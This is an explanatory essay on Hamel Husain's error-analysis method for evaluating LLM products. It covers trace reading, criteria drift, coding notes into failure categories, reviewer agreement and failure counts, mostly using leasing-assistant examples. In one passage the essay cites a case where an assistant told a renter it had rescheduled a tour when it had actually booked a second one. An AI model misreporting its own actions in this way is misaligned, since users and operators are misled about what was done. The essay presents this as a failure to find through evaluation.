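# Hamel Husain's error-analysis method for AI products

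## What Husain claims, and why reading comes before metrics

Hamel Husain's error-analysis method is a procedure for finding out how a product built on a large language model fails, and using those findings to decide what to measure. A team reads records of what its product did, writes notes on what went wrong, groups the notes into named kinds of failure and counts them. It chooses metrics only after that. None of these steps is new, but their order is contentious because much evaluation software comes with ready-made scores, and a team can have a dashboard running before anyone has read a conversation.

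Husain is a machine learning engineer with more than 20 years of experience, including time at Airbnb and GitHub, who now works as a consultant and teacher. *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, March 2025) sets out the method with examples from client work. He then wrote a long FAQ, *AI Evals*, with the computer scientist Shreya Shankar. Its central answer, *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, dates from June 2025, and the two revised it in September 2026. They warn that the FAQ contains "sharp opinions about what works in most cases".

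Husain and Shankar earn money from the subject by teaching a course, AI Evals for Engineers and PMs (product managers). Husain says it has had more than 5,000 students, and the FAQ prints a discount code for it between answers. The newsletter that published Husain and Shankar (2025), *Building eval systems that improve your AI product*, described the course as top-grossing. This financial interest is a reason to examine the claims closely, though a spreadsheet is enough to start trying the advice.

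Suppose a renter texts an apartment-leasing assistant on a Tuesday and asks for a tour two weeks from tomorrow. The assistant checks a calendar, retrieves the building's viewing rules and offers a Wednesday that is one week too early. The trace is the full record of that interaction: the renter's message, the calendar lookup, the retrieved rules and the reply. A product eval (short for evaluation) tests whether this particular assistant does what its makers want, such as offering the date the renter asked for. A few lines of code can check the date. Code is less useful for checking whether the assistant should have passed an upset renter to a human, so a team might use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to decide whether an output passes or fails one stated criterion. Product evals differ from the benchmarks that model companies publish, because a high score on graduate-level science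 questions is very little evidence of how an assistant handles a leasing calendar.

### The case against generic metrics

A generic metric is a ready-made score, such as "helpfulness", "coherence" or "hallucination", that is not based on the product's own failures. Husain calls such metrics "worse than useless", mainly because they give a false sense of progress. Husain reports seeing teams celebrate a 10 percent rise in a helpfulness score while their users still struggled with basic tasks, and compares this to speeding up a shop's website while the checkout is broken. Husain also objects that generic metrics divert attention, because a team with a dozen scores on its dashboard tries to raise all of them, including those irrelevant to what its users need.

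In *Evals* (2024), Husain describes a consulting session with Ali, a developer who had built a text-message service for people who look after elderly parents or disabled children. Ali had begun tracking coherence, fluency and relevance with a Microsoft toolkit, but did not know which part of the application to evaluate. Husain asked what it would mean if the score went from 3.72 one day to 4.2 the next, and answered that nobody could say. Husain suggested a spreadsheet of real conversations instead, with a column for what went wrong in each. One sample row describes an assistant that recommends respite care without acknowledging that it had discussed this with the same person a week earlier. Such a reply can be coherent and fluent, so scores for those qualities would probably not reveal the mistake.

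Husain wants metrics that name specific failures, such as "Calendar Scheduling Failure" and "Failure to Escalate To Human", the two examples in a March 2026 talk, *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*. If either one rises, a team knows where to look. He still gives generic scores a minor role. According to *AI Evals*, experienced practitioners can use them to pick out traces worth reading, and similarity measures remain useful in search and retrieval.

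In *Are evals dead?*, Rogerio Chaves fully agrees with Husain that ready-made metrics add no real value, even though he is writing for LangWatch, an evaluation vendor with something to lose if that is true. He adds his own reason, which is that the large AI labs have already trained their models hard to be helpful and coherent, so these metrics are unlikely to distinguish a good product from a bad one.

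The logical part of the argument holds up without data, since a team cannot learn what to fix from a score that does not correspond to any identifiable failure. The empirical parts are weaker. Husain says that generic scores do not correlate with real user problems, but publishes no correlations. Husain also calls error analysis "consistently the highest-ROI activity" in AI development (ROI is return on investment), an observation from consulting for more than 30 companies. Husain reports that at one of them, Nurture Boss, an apartment-leasing assistant went from handling dates correctly 33 percent of the time to 95 percent. But Husain gives no figures for the companies as a group, and does not compare error analysis with other uses of the same hours, which are considerable. Husain and Shankar say in *AI Evals* that error analysis and evaluation have taken 60 to 80 percent of development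 time on their projects.

### Criteria drift

Husain's deeper argument is meant to rule out even metrics tailored to a team's product if the team writes them before reading any traces. Reviewers change their standards as they read outputs, so criteria written beforehand are partly guesses about what the team's own experts will care about. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) named this change criteria drift.

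They observed it while testing their prototype, EvalGen, which helps developers build automatic checks. A language model proposes criteria and writes several candidate checks for each one, the developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and the program keeps the candidates that best agree with those marks. The researchers recruited nine practitioners through a Twitter post, all with experience building products on language models. Each thought aloud while using the tool for up to 40 minutes. The outputs came from a small task in which GPT-3.5 had to extract up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence, without treating hashtags as entities.

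Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they had not foreseen, and they also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two participants, for example, first marked an output as bad if any extracted entity was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that "most" entities be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that some outputs contained "#justdoit" while others turned "#Nike" into "Nike", and wondered what the rule against hashtags was meant to forbid, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Of two others who had the same rule, one wanted Nike left out altogether and the other only wanted the symbol removed. EvalGen gave both the same check for the hash character, which suited only the second.

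Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to find their criteria. Husain saw something similar with Phillip Carter at Honeycomb, a software company whose Query Assistant turns plain-language questions into database queries. While reviewing outputs, Carter realised that "I wasn't being consistent about how I judged certain edge cases", as Husain quotes him. This is one reviewer's remark, and it describes inconsistency more than a change of standard. But it does show that reading outputs helped an expert see his own standards, as Husain says it does.

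A study of this kind can establish that criteria drift exists and what forms it takes, but not how common or large it is among product teams, or whether it stops. The researchers suspect that the drift would have continued with more time, because participants were fitting their criteria to the outputs in front of them, but they acknowledge that nobody had time for many rounds. Most importantly for Husain's purposes, the study did not test whether people who read outputs first end up with better checks than people who write criteria first. Two participants chose to grade outputs before picking criteria and were glad they did, which is encouraging but doesn't show that their checks were better. Husain said in *The Revenge of the Data Scientist* that the paper had "validated" criteria drift, which is a stronger claim than a study of nine people and one task can support.

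Two details in the same study complicate the case for reading first. Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well the machine-suggested criteria matched what they wanted, so many criteria may be foreseeable, even if their exact meanings are not. Also, the change from "all proper nouns" to "most" could mean that reading outputs helped participants understand the task better, but it could equally mean that they lowered their standards as they got used to what the model could do. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

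Later research on related questions also finds that human judgments of AI output change, though neither of the next two studies replicates the 2024 result. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million blind votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They kept only pairs of models that had not changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes that rated both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and averaged 17.1 percent over the period. The share also rose among votes cast by the same person. In the 2024 votes, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend. In this study, people's standards became stricter over months, apparently because better models kept arriving. An expert's pass rate for a product could therefore fall while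 the product stays the same.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant, but each researcher's two ratings agreed only moderately (an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The researchers gave qualities such as originality and clarity similar weight both times. Some of what looks like drift in a single reviewer may therefore be noise rather than a change in priorities.

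*AI Evals* advises teams to read some outputs before writing a detailed rubric, and to revise the rubric periodically. Husain and Shankar give the example of a support agent that correctly passes refund requests to a human, as company policy requires. A reviewer might realise only after reading several of these exchanges that the process itself frustrates customers. A reviewer working through a checklist would have ticked "followed the policy" and moved on. Mistakes in the rubric matter more with an LLM judge, because it applies the standard in its instructions to every output, even if the team's expert has since dropped that standard.

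### Where the coding terms come from

Husain and Shankar call the note-writing step open coding and the grouping step axial coding. "Coding" here means labeling data, not programming. The terms come from grounded theory, an approach to qualitative research that the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced in the 1960s. Researchers using it build categories from interviews or field notes instead of testing a hypothesis they already hold. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), a study of errors in models that handle both images and text, defines open coding as attaching initial descriptive labels to raw observations and axial coding as grouping related labels into higher-level categories. Shankar and colleagues used both techniques on the transcripts of their nine sessions.

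In the original technique of axial coding, the researcher sorts labels into categories and also works out how the categories relate, for instance which conditions lead to which consequences. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), which examines security flaws that AI agents leave behind when they repair code, uses the tradition more fully. Its first author organised the initial labels along four dimensions (the type of failure, which role in the system originated it, the stage at which it entered, and its location in the code) and then refined the results in a further round called selective coding. Husain asks only for a list of failure categories and a count of each. This is easier for a busy product team, and it fits Husain and Shankar's advice to leave causes until the team has decided which problems to fix. But a plain list does not show when one failure produces another.

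### Whether evals should come first

Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher and the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, shares Husain's enthusiasm for error analysis but appears to put the steps in the opposite order. In *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 1*, Ng (2025) wrote, "Before analyzing errors, we first have to decide what is an error," and so "the first step is to put in evals." In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar answer "Generally no" to the question of whether to write evaluators before building features. They argue that a language model can fail in too many ways for anyone to anticipate, so a team should write evaluators for errors it has discovered rather than ones it imagines. They make an exception for constraints known in advance, such as a rule against mentioning competitors.

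This disagreement is partly about what "error analysis" means. Ng uses the term for finding the faulty step in a chain. The follow-up letter, *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 2*, gives the example of a research assistant that writes search queries, fetches pages and drafts a report. If the reports are poor, a developer reads the traces to see which of those steps most often did worse than a human would have. Husain's failure categories describe what went wrong for the user, and the diagnosis comes later. It makes sense to want a measure of failure before error analysis in Ng's sense, but much less sense to demand one before error analysis in Husain's, because its purpose is to find out what the failures are.

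Ng's letter also gives advice much like Husain's. Ng says that with generative AI, it typically works better to build a quick prototype and examine a handful of outputs by hand than to define an error metric ahead of time. For example, software that reads invoices might get the due date or the currency wrong, or confuse the payer's address with the biller's. Ng contrasts this with older systems that only sorted inputs into two classes and so could be wrong in only two ways. This contrast helps explain why choosing a metric first became a habit in machine learning. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018) lists the choice of a single metric several chapters before error analysis on its contents page, and in its running example, a cat detector, it is clear from the start what counts as a mistake. The book's error analysis still resembles Husain's, since Ng describes filling in a spreadsheet,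 with comments, while looking through about 100 misclassified images.

Ng and Husain still differ over how much to read, and for how long. Ng thinks a handful of outputs is enough before the first evals, and complains in another letter, *We Iterate on Models. We Can Iterate on Evals, Too*, that many teams rely on human inspection for longer than they should. Husain wants far more reading at the start and regular reading afterwards. In response to Ng's point that a team must first decide what counts as an error, Husain's method implies that an expert can recognise a bad answer before being able to state the rule it breaks. The 2024 study gives that reply some support, but its participants were satisfied with machine-suggested criteria, which favours Ng's view because it suggests that a rough first set of evals need not be far off. Nobody seems to have compared the two orders directly. For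 a product with many legal or contractual rules, Husain's exception for known constraints might cover so much that the two approaches would look alike in practice.

### The claim that evals are unnecessary

A more basic objection spread in 2025, when several founders declared that most AI products could do without evals. One widely noticed post, *Evals are a scam. And we're being gaslit into believing they aren't*, argued that most teams need "logging, QA, and taste". Its author admitted to running a startup that had raised money to sell evals. *The Return of the Eval*, a 2026 retrospective, credits the post to Alex Reibman and traces much of the frustration to teams that had spent weeks labelling examples by hand, only for a better model to make the failures disappear. Critics also pointed to Claude Code, Anthropic's very successful programming assistant, which was said to have no evals.

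Shankar replied in an essay, "In Defense of AI Evals, for Everyone", that teams of this sort often do evaluate their products, only informally. This seems partly right, but it risks making the claim true by definition, since any team that looks at its own product would then count as doing evals. Chaves sets that reply aside and asks only whether a team should write its evals down. He answers that it depends, and that coding assistants are unusually well suited to doing without written evals. Labs can train models on code with automatic checks of correctness, programmers notice mistakes and complain about them loudly, and most of those mistakes do little harm. An assistant that advises people caring for a disabled child has few of these advantages.

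The Claude Code example has also become less convincing. Anthropic says on its engineering blog that the product started with fast iteration on feedback from employees and outside users, and that the team added evals later, at first for narrow matters such as concision and file edits. It says more generally that informal methods work during early prototyping but start to fail once a product is widely used, when users report that it feels worse and the team has no way to check.

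Some of the hostility was directed at practices Husain also criticizes. The blogger Steve argues that the backlash was mainly against "eval theatre", meaning dashboards where a number moves from 0.71 to 0.74 and nobody knows what either figure means or would have acted differently if it had fallen. Reibman's alternative of logging, quality checks and taste is also close to the first half of Husain's method, in which somebody with good judgment reads the logs. The two sides disagree about what should happen after the reading, especially about how many of the failures a team finds deserve an automated test.

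## Choosing traces, choosing a reviewer and writing notes

A busy product produces far more traces than anyone can read, so error analysis starts with choosing which ones to review. This choice limits which failures reviewers can note, categorize and measure.

### Which traces to read

*How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) compares five ways of choosing traces and gives a limitation of each. Random selection gives every trace the same chance of being chosen, but a small batch can easily miss rare problems. Clustering software groups traces with similar content, and the reviewer opens a few from each group. This brings in unusual topics, but the result depends on how the software measures similarity. If it groups a leasing assistant's conversations by subject, tours booked for the right day and the wrong day will be in the same group, and a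 reviewer who opens two of them may miss the wrong bookings.

A team can also use a signal to choose traces. It might read those with extreme values, such as very slow replies or an unusual number of tool calls. But these values may have nothing to do with quality, and they won't reveal a fast reply that quotes the wrong rent. The team can also use a classifier, either an existing evaluator or another model, to flag likely failures, but this skews the selection towards problems the classifier can already detect. Complaints reveal real dissatisfaction but miss whatever users don't report. A renter may not know that an answer is wrong, or may give up and rent elsewhere without complaining.

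Husain and Shankar advise teams to explore broadly at first, rely more on signals as they learn, and keep some random traces in every batch. Only the random traces directly show how common a failure is. If half of the complaints involve a missed handover to a human, that doesn't mean half of all conversations do. When a team knows a failure is rare, Husain and Shankar recommend searching for signs of it, such as repeated retries or a particular sequence of tool calls, until the team has enough examples to define it well.

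### When synthetic inputs are a fair substitute

A product that has not launched has no traces from real users, so a team can have a language model write the users' messages. Husain did this with Rechat, whose assistant helps estate agents. The team listed four features (such as property search), four scenarios (such as a search with no matches) and four personas (such as a first-time buyer), giving 64 combinations. The combination of market analysis, no matches and an investor led to a request for comparable prices and rental yields near a particular address. The team then ran such requests through the real assistant and read the traces.

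The model writes only the user's side, because any answers it invented would introduce its own biases. The requests draw on real listings and calendars, and the team checks that each one triggers the intended situation. For example, a "no matches" search must return nothing. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar add that a team should write the first 20 combinations by hand. A model can then propose more, and a separate prompt turns them into natural language to avoid repetitive phrasing.

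Synthetic inputs are a fair substitute before launch, or when a team wants to provoke a known but rare failure. They cannot show how often a failure occurs in production. Husain and Shankar also warn against relying on them for legal filings and medical records, for languages with little training data, and for user groups that models tend to misrepresent. The features, scenarios and personas are also the team's guesses about its users, so choosing them partly brings back the problem of writing criteria before reading anything. *Error analysis to find failure modes* (Strick van Linschoten, 2025), a set of notes from Husain and Shankar's course, lists overly narrow dimensions as a pitfall.

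Real messages can also be stranger than invented ones. In the recorded interview *How to Master AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar review conversations from Nurture Boss, the apartment-leasing company. Husain could barely follow one renter's muddled, misspelled texts about whether the bathroom should connect to the bedroom. He says synthetic data has worked at dozens of companies, but he publishes no comparison between the failures it exposed and those that real users later encountered.

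### How many traces are enough

Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, advise a team to gather about 100 varied traces and annotate at least the first 30 by hand. An AI agent may then suggest which traces to read next. The team stops when further traces neither add failure categories nor change existing ones, which is called saturation.

Husain and Shankar are not quite consistent about whether anyone must read all 100 traces. In this answer they recommend "reviewing at least 100 traces", but in their main answer on error analysis, which they revised on the same day, they write that with an agent's help "you no longer have to read all 100 sequentially". They may mean that the agent changes only the reading order, but a team could interpret the main answer as allowing it to stop after 40.

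The numbers are rules of thumb. According to Strick van Linschoten, Husain told students that 100 was "just a magic number to get you started", and that reading that many traces could take about an hour. In the interview, Husain similarly estimates 30 seconds or less per trace. That pace is plausible for text messages about apartments, but much less so for an agent that worked for an hour and consulted dozens of documents.

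How much the stopping rule can establish depends on the chance that a random sample misses a failure. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of all traces, a trace chosen at random has a chance of 1 − *p* of not containing it. If a reviewer reads *n* random traces, the chance that none of them contains the failure is therefore (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of traces with the failure | Chance of missing it in 30 traces | In 100 traces | In 300 traces |
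|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 0.6% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 90% | 74% |

Reading 100 traces is therefore very likely to turn up any failure that affects one conversation in 20. Reading 30 is less safe than it looks, because the reviewer has to recognise a pattern, and a single odd reply is easy to dismiss. At a 5 percent failure rate, there is a 55 percent chance that 30 traces contain the failure once or not at all.

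The main weakness of stopping at saturation is that it can miss rare failures. If a product has ten different failures that each affect 1 percent of traces, someone who reads 100 random traces will on average miss three or four of the ten, and may well think there is nothing new to find. Saturation is good evidence that the reviewer has seen the common failures, but not that rare ones are absent, and some of the rare ones may be the most harmful. A deliberately varied set of traces could miss fewer or more failures than a random one, depending on whether it includes the conditions that cause them.

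Reviewers are more likely to find rare failures if they repeat the review with new traces. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar suggest reading at least 100 fresh traces in each review cycle, and say cycles typically last two to four weeks. After three random batches of 100, the chance of having missed a failure that affects 1 percent of traces falls to 5 percent, provided the product has not changed in the meantime.

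### The benevolent dictator

Husain and Shankar recommend that small and medium-sized companies appoint a single domain expert as a "benevolent dictator". Others may give their views, but this person decides whether an output passes. Husain (2024), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, had earlier called this role the principal domain expert. His examples include a psychologist for a mental health assistant, a lawyer for software that analyses legal documents, and a customer service director for a support chatbot. In a small company it might be the founder. He calls it "a recipe for disaster" when developers take on the role themselves or give it to a convenient stand-in such as their boss, though he makes an exception for independent developers who are honest about what they know.

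The main argument for using one reviewer is that it keeps the expense down. Husain told Lenny's Podcast (2025) that many teams get bogged down when a committee does the open coding, and that the process must not become too expensive to carry out. He said the right person is often the product manager. One reviewer should also be more consistent than a group, although even one person's standards will change over time (criteria drift).

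In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar discourage outsourcing because an outside labeller lacks an expert's unspoken knowledge of users, and the team loses the understanding of its product that comes from reading traces. They allow it for mechanical tasks, such as checking whether an email address is valid, and for work like translation that needs little knowledge of the product. They also accept hiring an outside expert to act as the team's own. AnkiHub, for example, brought in fourth-year medical students to evaluate its medical search system.

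The idea of a benevolent dictator fits awkwardly with the Field Guide, in which Husain writes about empowering domain experts and praises teams that recognise stakeholders may have contradictory criteria and reconcile them "rather than imposing a single standard". The two pieces of advice are compatible if the expert listens first and decides afterwards. But some criteria can't be reconciled, and a dictator who has the last word on those does impose a single standard. For example, a leasing company's sales director may want every conversation to end with a booked tour, while a colleague responsible for legal compliance wants the assistant to promise less and hand over to a human sooner.

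An unnoticed blind spot is more worrying than an open disagreement. *Build an expert judge*, Google's guidance on Chrome for Developers, accepts one expert as a starting point but warns that an LLM judge built on one person's labels will inherit that person's biases. It calls three or more experts "the gold standard". For teams that have only one, it suggests that the expert relabel a random tenth of the data a week later without looking at the earlier verdicts. This would expose inconsistency but not bias. An expert who never notices that the assistant's messages confuse people with limited English will miss the problem both times. Husain suggests checking assumptions against user feedback, which is better suited to finding blind spots. He suggests this only for teams that rely on their leadership for expertise, but it seems wise for any lone expert.

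Larger organisations, and products that serve several fields or cultures, may need more than one reviewer, and the number depends on what the team wants to learn. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) ran simulations based on sets of human ratings, many of them about toxic or offensive content. Capturing the full range of opinion often took more than ten raters per item. When the aim was only to match the majority view, adding items helped more than adding raters. Korn and Welty studied comparisons between models, not the search for failures, so their results give some indirect support for spending limited review time on more traces instead of more opinions about each, at least where experts would broadly agree.

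### Measuring agreement between reviewers

When several people review, Husain and Shankar want them to label the same traces independently and then calculate Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers each fail 20 of the same 100 replies and give the same verdict on 80. That sounds respectable. But if each had failed a fifth of the replies at random, they would both pass 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8) and both fail 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2), and so agree on 68 percent without reading a word. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved above chance by the most they could have achieved:

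(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The score here is low because the reviewers agreed on only a third of the 30 replies that at least one of them failed. Both failed 10 of these, and each failed another 10 that the other passed. If each had failed half of all the replies, the same 80 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

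There is no fixed standard for a good agreement score. Chrome for Developers recommends at least 0.61. Eugene Yan considers 0.4 to 0.6 substantial agreement and says that human reviewers often score as low as 0.2 to 0.3 (*Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, 2025).

*Case Study* (Husain, 2026) describes a lesson planner at Nova Escola, a Brazilian education nonprofit with about a million monthly users. Two annotators there agreed less often than chance, giving a kappa below zero. The team concluded that it had not defined a good lesson plan clearly enough, so it rewrote the rubric with its teaching experts and labelled the data again. It had written the original rubric before doing any error analysis, and most of its criteria covered failures that never appeared.

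Husain presents this as a lesson about vague definitions, but it is also a reason not to rely on a single reviewer. With only one annotator, the team would have seen no disagreement and might have kept the vague rubric. Asking a second person to label a few dozen traces is an easy precaution, even if the benevolent dictator still decides every disputed case.

Yan also says that after looking at hundreds of samples, tired annotators can miss as many as half of the defects. He bases this on experience and gives no data, but even if it is only roughly right, it weakens the case for saturation. If a tired reviewer overlooks half the instances of a failure that affects 5 percent of traces, the chance of getting through 100 random traces without noting it rises from 0.6 percent to about 8 percent. A tired reviewer also stops finding new kinds of failure, and may mistake this for saturation.

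### Open coding, one trace at a time

Husain and Shankar compare open coding, the note-writing step, to journaling. In an invented example, a renter texts a leasing assistant to ask whether a two-bedroom apartment is still free, and mentions a 70-pound dog. The building does not accept dogs over 50 pounds, but the assistant replies that the apartment is available and the building is pet-friendly, and books a tour for Thursday. When the renter asks for the pet application form, the assistant says it can't send documents.

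In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar advise reviewers to read what the user saw first and open the technical record afterwards. They want an expert to ask whether the user got the right outcome, not whether a tool call succeeded. Every tool call in this trace succeeded and the conversation reads well, so a developer might pass it, but someone who manages the building would question "pet-friendly".

That reply is the first failure, and a beginner should normally note it and move on. The wasted tour follows from it, so correcting the answer about the dog would probably prevent the tour too. The missing form is a separate problem, and Husain and Shankar let more experienced reviewers record independent failures in the same trace. A team that never does this will undercount problems that tend to occur late in a conversation, because its reviewers will stop at earlier ones.

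The missing form is worth recording even though the model is not at fault. The company never gave the assistant a way to send documents, but the renter still left without the form. Husain and Shankar give a similar example of a support agent that reports a shipped order without a tracking link because it cannot fetch one. The fix may be ordinary engineering work that needs no eval.

The reviewer should not yet try to explain the mistake about the dog. The assistant may never have received the weight limit, or it may have received it and failed to apply it. Finding out which takes time, and the team does not yet know whether the problem is common enough to be worth investigating. Husain and Shankar say that leaving causes for later produces better notes and lets people read more traces.

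A useful note on this trace would be, "Renter said the dog weighs 70 lb. Assistant called the building pet-friendly and booked a tour, but the limit is 50 lb." Anyone can group that note with similar ones a week later. "Bad answer" would be useless because it could describe almost any failure. "Retrieval bug" is a guess about the cause and omits what happened to the renter.

Short notes are enough for discovering failures, but a team needs longer critiques if it wants to use them as examples in the instructions for an LLM judge. In *How to Master AI Evals*, Husain jots down fragments such as "rendered markdown in a text message", where formatting symbols would have cluttered a renter's phone, and urges people not to debate each trace. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, he calls terse critiques a common mistake and wants them detailed enough for a new employee to understand.

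### Pass or fail instead of a score

Alongside the note, the reviewer marks the trace as pass or fail. Husain and Shankar prefer this to a 1-to-5 scale because people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and often choose the middle to avoid a decision. The note records the nuance that a pass-or-fail verdict leaves out. To track gradual progress, a team can split a quality into several yes-or-no checks, such as whether each of five expected facts appears. Yan also prefers pass or fail. He adds that managers sometimes ask for finer scores so that they can adjust the threshold later, but in his experience they have never done so. For subjective qualities such as concision, he prefers to compare two outputs and allow ties.

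If reviewers use a rating scale consistently, it usually needs a smaller sample than a binary label to detect a difference, because reducing five levels to two loses information. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar say that rating scales need larger samples, but this is true only if the extra levels are mostly noise. That may often be the case, and a team could check it.

Choosing between pass and fail still requires judgment. In one of Husain's example critiques, an assistant cancels a flight without asking the user to confirm. He passes it because it did what the user asked, but he calls the missing confirmation a "critical oversight". Another expert could reasonably fail it. The binary verdict makes this disagreement visible, and the team then has to decide whether confirmation is a requirement.

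### A viewer for reading traces

Husain calls a custom trace viewer the most important investment an AI team can make. A good one shows the conversation as the user saw it and puts everything the reviewer needs on the same screen. For the renter with the dog, that would include the building's pet policy. The viewer hides technical details until the reviewer opens them, and has keyboard shortcuts for recording a verdict and moving to the next trace. The viewer Nurture Boss built could also filter conversations by property and by channel (voice, text or chat).

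Reviewing traces without a purpose-built interface can be tedious. In *Claude's new auto eval tool*, Husain (2026) describes trying Anthropic's software with a colleague on traces from a leasing assistant. The software put long conversations into text files and prompted them to report wrong labels in a separate chat. They eventually had it build a web page for the review.

Husain's claim in the Field Guide that teams with well-designed viewers "iterate 10x faster" than teams without them is much harder to accept. He does not say what counts as an iteration, how many teams he compared or how he measured their speed, and teams that build good tools may be faster for other reasons. The figure is also hard to reconcile with his and Shankar's estimate that error analysis and evaluation take 60 to 80 percent of development time on their projects. Eliminating that work would make development only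 2.5 to 5 times faster. The claim might be true of reading traces alone, if the reviewer previously had to look up each detail in a different system.

A spreadsheet is enough to begin with, as Husain says. He also says that a team can now build a viewer in hours with an AI coding assistant. If it takes only hours, even a modest time saving would justify building one.

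## Grouping the notes, counting failures and deciding what to measure

After open coding, a team has dozens of differently worded notes, many about the same few problems. Axial coding sorts these notes into failure categories. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar call it the most important step in error analysis. The failure counts and every decision a team bases on them depend on this sorting.

### From notes to failure categories

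The eight notes below are invented, but they resemble the ones a reviewer of the leasing assistant might write.

| Note | First grouping | Final category |
|---|---|---|
| Renter asked for a tour "two weeks from tomorrow". Assistant offered a day one week too early. | Scheduling issues | Wrong date |
| Renter asked for "this Saturday". Assistant booked the Saturday after. | Scheduling issues | Wrong date |
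| Renter moved a tour from Thursday to Friday. Assistant booked Friday but left Thursday's tour in place. | Scheduling issues | Old tour not cancelled |
| Renter asked twice for a person. Assistant kept answering. | Communication issues | Did not hand over to a human |
| Renter reported water coming through the ceiling. Assistant gave the office hours. | Communication issues | Did not hand over to a human |
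| Renter said she needed two bedrooms. Assistant later quoted one-bedroom rents. | Communication issues | Lost context |
| Renter split one question across three texts. Assistant answered only the last. | Communication issues | Lost context |
| Text message arrived full of asterisks and square brackets. | Communication issues | Formatting symbols in a text |

"Communication issues" is too broad because it combines problems that need different fixes. The leaking ceiling needs a member of staff, while the asterisks may need only one more line in the assistant's instructions. "Scheduling issues" is also too broad, though less obviously. The assistant booked the wrong Saturday because it worked out the date incorrectly, but the leftover tour may exist because the assistant has a tool for booking tours and none for moving them. In *How to Master AI Evals*, Husain describes a similar case he found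 in the Nurture Boss data, in which the assistant told a renter that it had rescheduled a tour when it had booked a second one.

*AI Evals* has a similar example from ordinary software. A language model might put "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" into one category called "login issues". The first is a stability problem and the second a performance problem, so they need different fixes, and a team couldn't tell from a count of "login issues" which to work on.

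A good category is specific, lets a reviewer answer yes or no, and suggests a fix. For "wrong date", for example, the reviewer asks whether the assistant offered or booked a date other than the one the renter asked for. Shankar suggests imagining that someone else has to label traces with the category. She says she wouldn't know what Husain meant if he asked her to mark "temporal issues", and that something like "date formatting error" would be clearer.

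A label can point towards a fix without naming a cause. An engineer who sees "Wrong date" knows to check the date handling, whether the model miscounted the weeks or never received today's date. Husain's example in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* instead sorts 20 failed interactions by root cause, with eight under "Missing User Education". Labelling by cause is riskier at this stage, because the team has to sort the notes again if the supposed cause turns out to be wrong.

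Teams can also make categories too narrow. "Wrong tone for investor" and "too casual for luxury buyer" describe one problem, a tone that doesn't suit the client. Husain and Shankar recommend fewer than ten main categories. They also suggest a "none of the above" option when sorting notes, since a growing number of notes there means that a category is missing.

### Counting failures in 100 traces

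Suppose a reviewer reads 100 random traces and fails 40 of them, recording the first failure in each. The notes sort into 12 missed handovers to a human, 9 wrong dates, 7 cases of lost context, and 12 failures spread over smaller categories. The three named categories make up 28 of the 40 failures, or 70 percent, so the team can concentrate on those three problems.

The individual figures are rough. Missed handovers occurred in 12 percent of the sample, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 20 percent. For a company with 10,000 conversations a month, that is about 700 to 2,000 missed handovers. The order of the top categories is also uncertain. If missed handovers and wrong dates were equally common, 21 such failures would still split 12 to 9 or more unevenly about two-thirds of the time. The sample is large enough to distinguish a category with 12 failures from one with a single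 failure, but not to establish which of the top two is more common.

Husain counts failures with a spreadsheet pivot table and calls the result a "rough cut". That seems good enough for deciding where to start, but it is too rough to show that a fix worked. If the next 100 traces contained 6 missed handovers instead of 12, the drop could easily be chance.

Severity can change the ranking. Suppose a missed handover takes up 10 minutes of the leasing staff's time on average, and a wrong date takes up 40 because somebody waits for a renter who never comes. The 12 missed handovers then take 120 minutes and the 9 wrong dates take 360, so the dates come first. But one of the missed handovers might be the leaking ceiling, and the damage from that could exceed the harm from all the other failures combined. An average wouldn't show this, so the team would do better to give urgent repairs their own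 category and fix it first, even if it contains only one trace. Husain similarly says in *How to Master AI Evals* that a product manager may put handover failures first, although they are less frequent, if each one is catastrophic.

These costs are guesses for choosing what to work on. They shouldn't be used in a weighted score on a dashboard, because that score would be as hard to interpret as a generic metric. Husain and Shankar prefer to report the share of examples that pass every check, with separate figures if necessary for failures that should block a release and failures the company can tolerate.

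### Two biases in the counts

Recording only the first failure in each trace undercounts later failures, which can make a successful fix look harmful. Suppose wrong dates occur in 15 of the 100 traces, but in 6 of those the assistant had already lost context, so the reviewer records only 9. If the team then fixes the lost context and the date mistakes were independent of it, the next 100 traces may show 15 wrong dates, and the fix will appear to have broken the scheduling. A team can avoid this by going back through the sample and answering the yes-or-no question for each of its top categories in every trace, whatever went wrong earlier.

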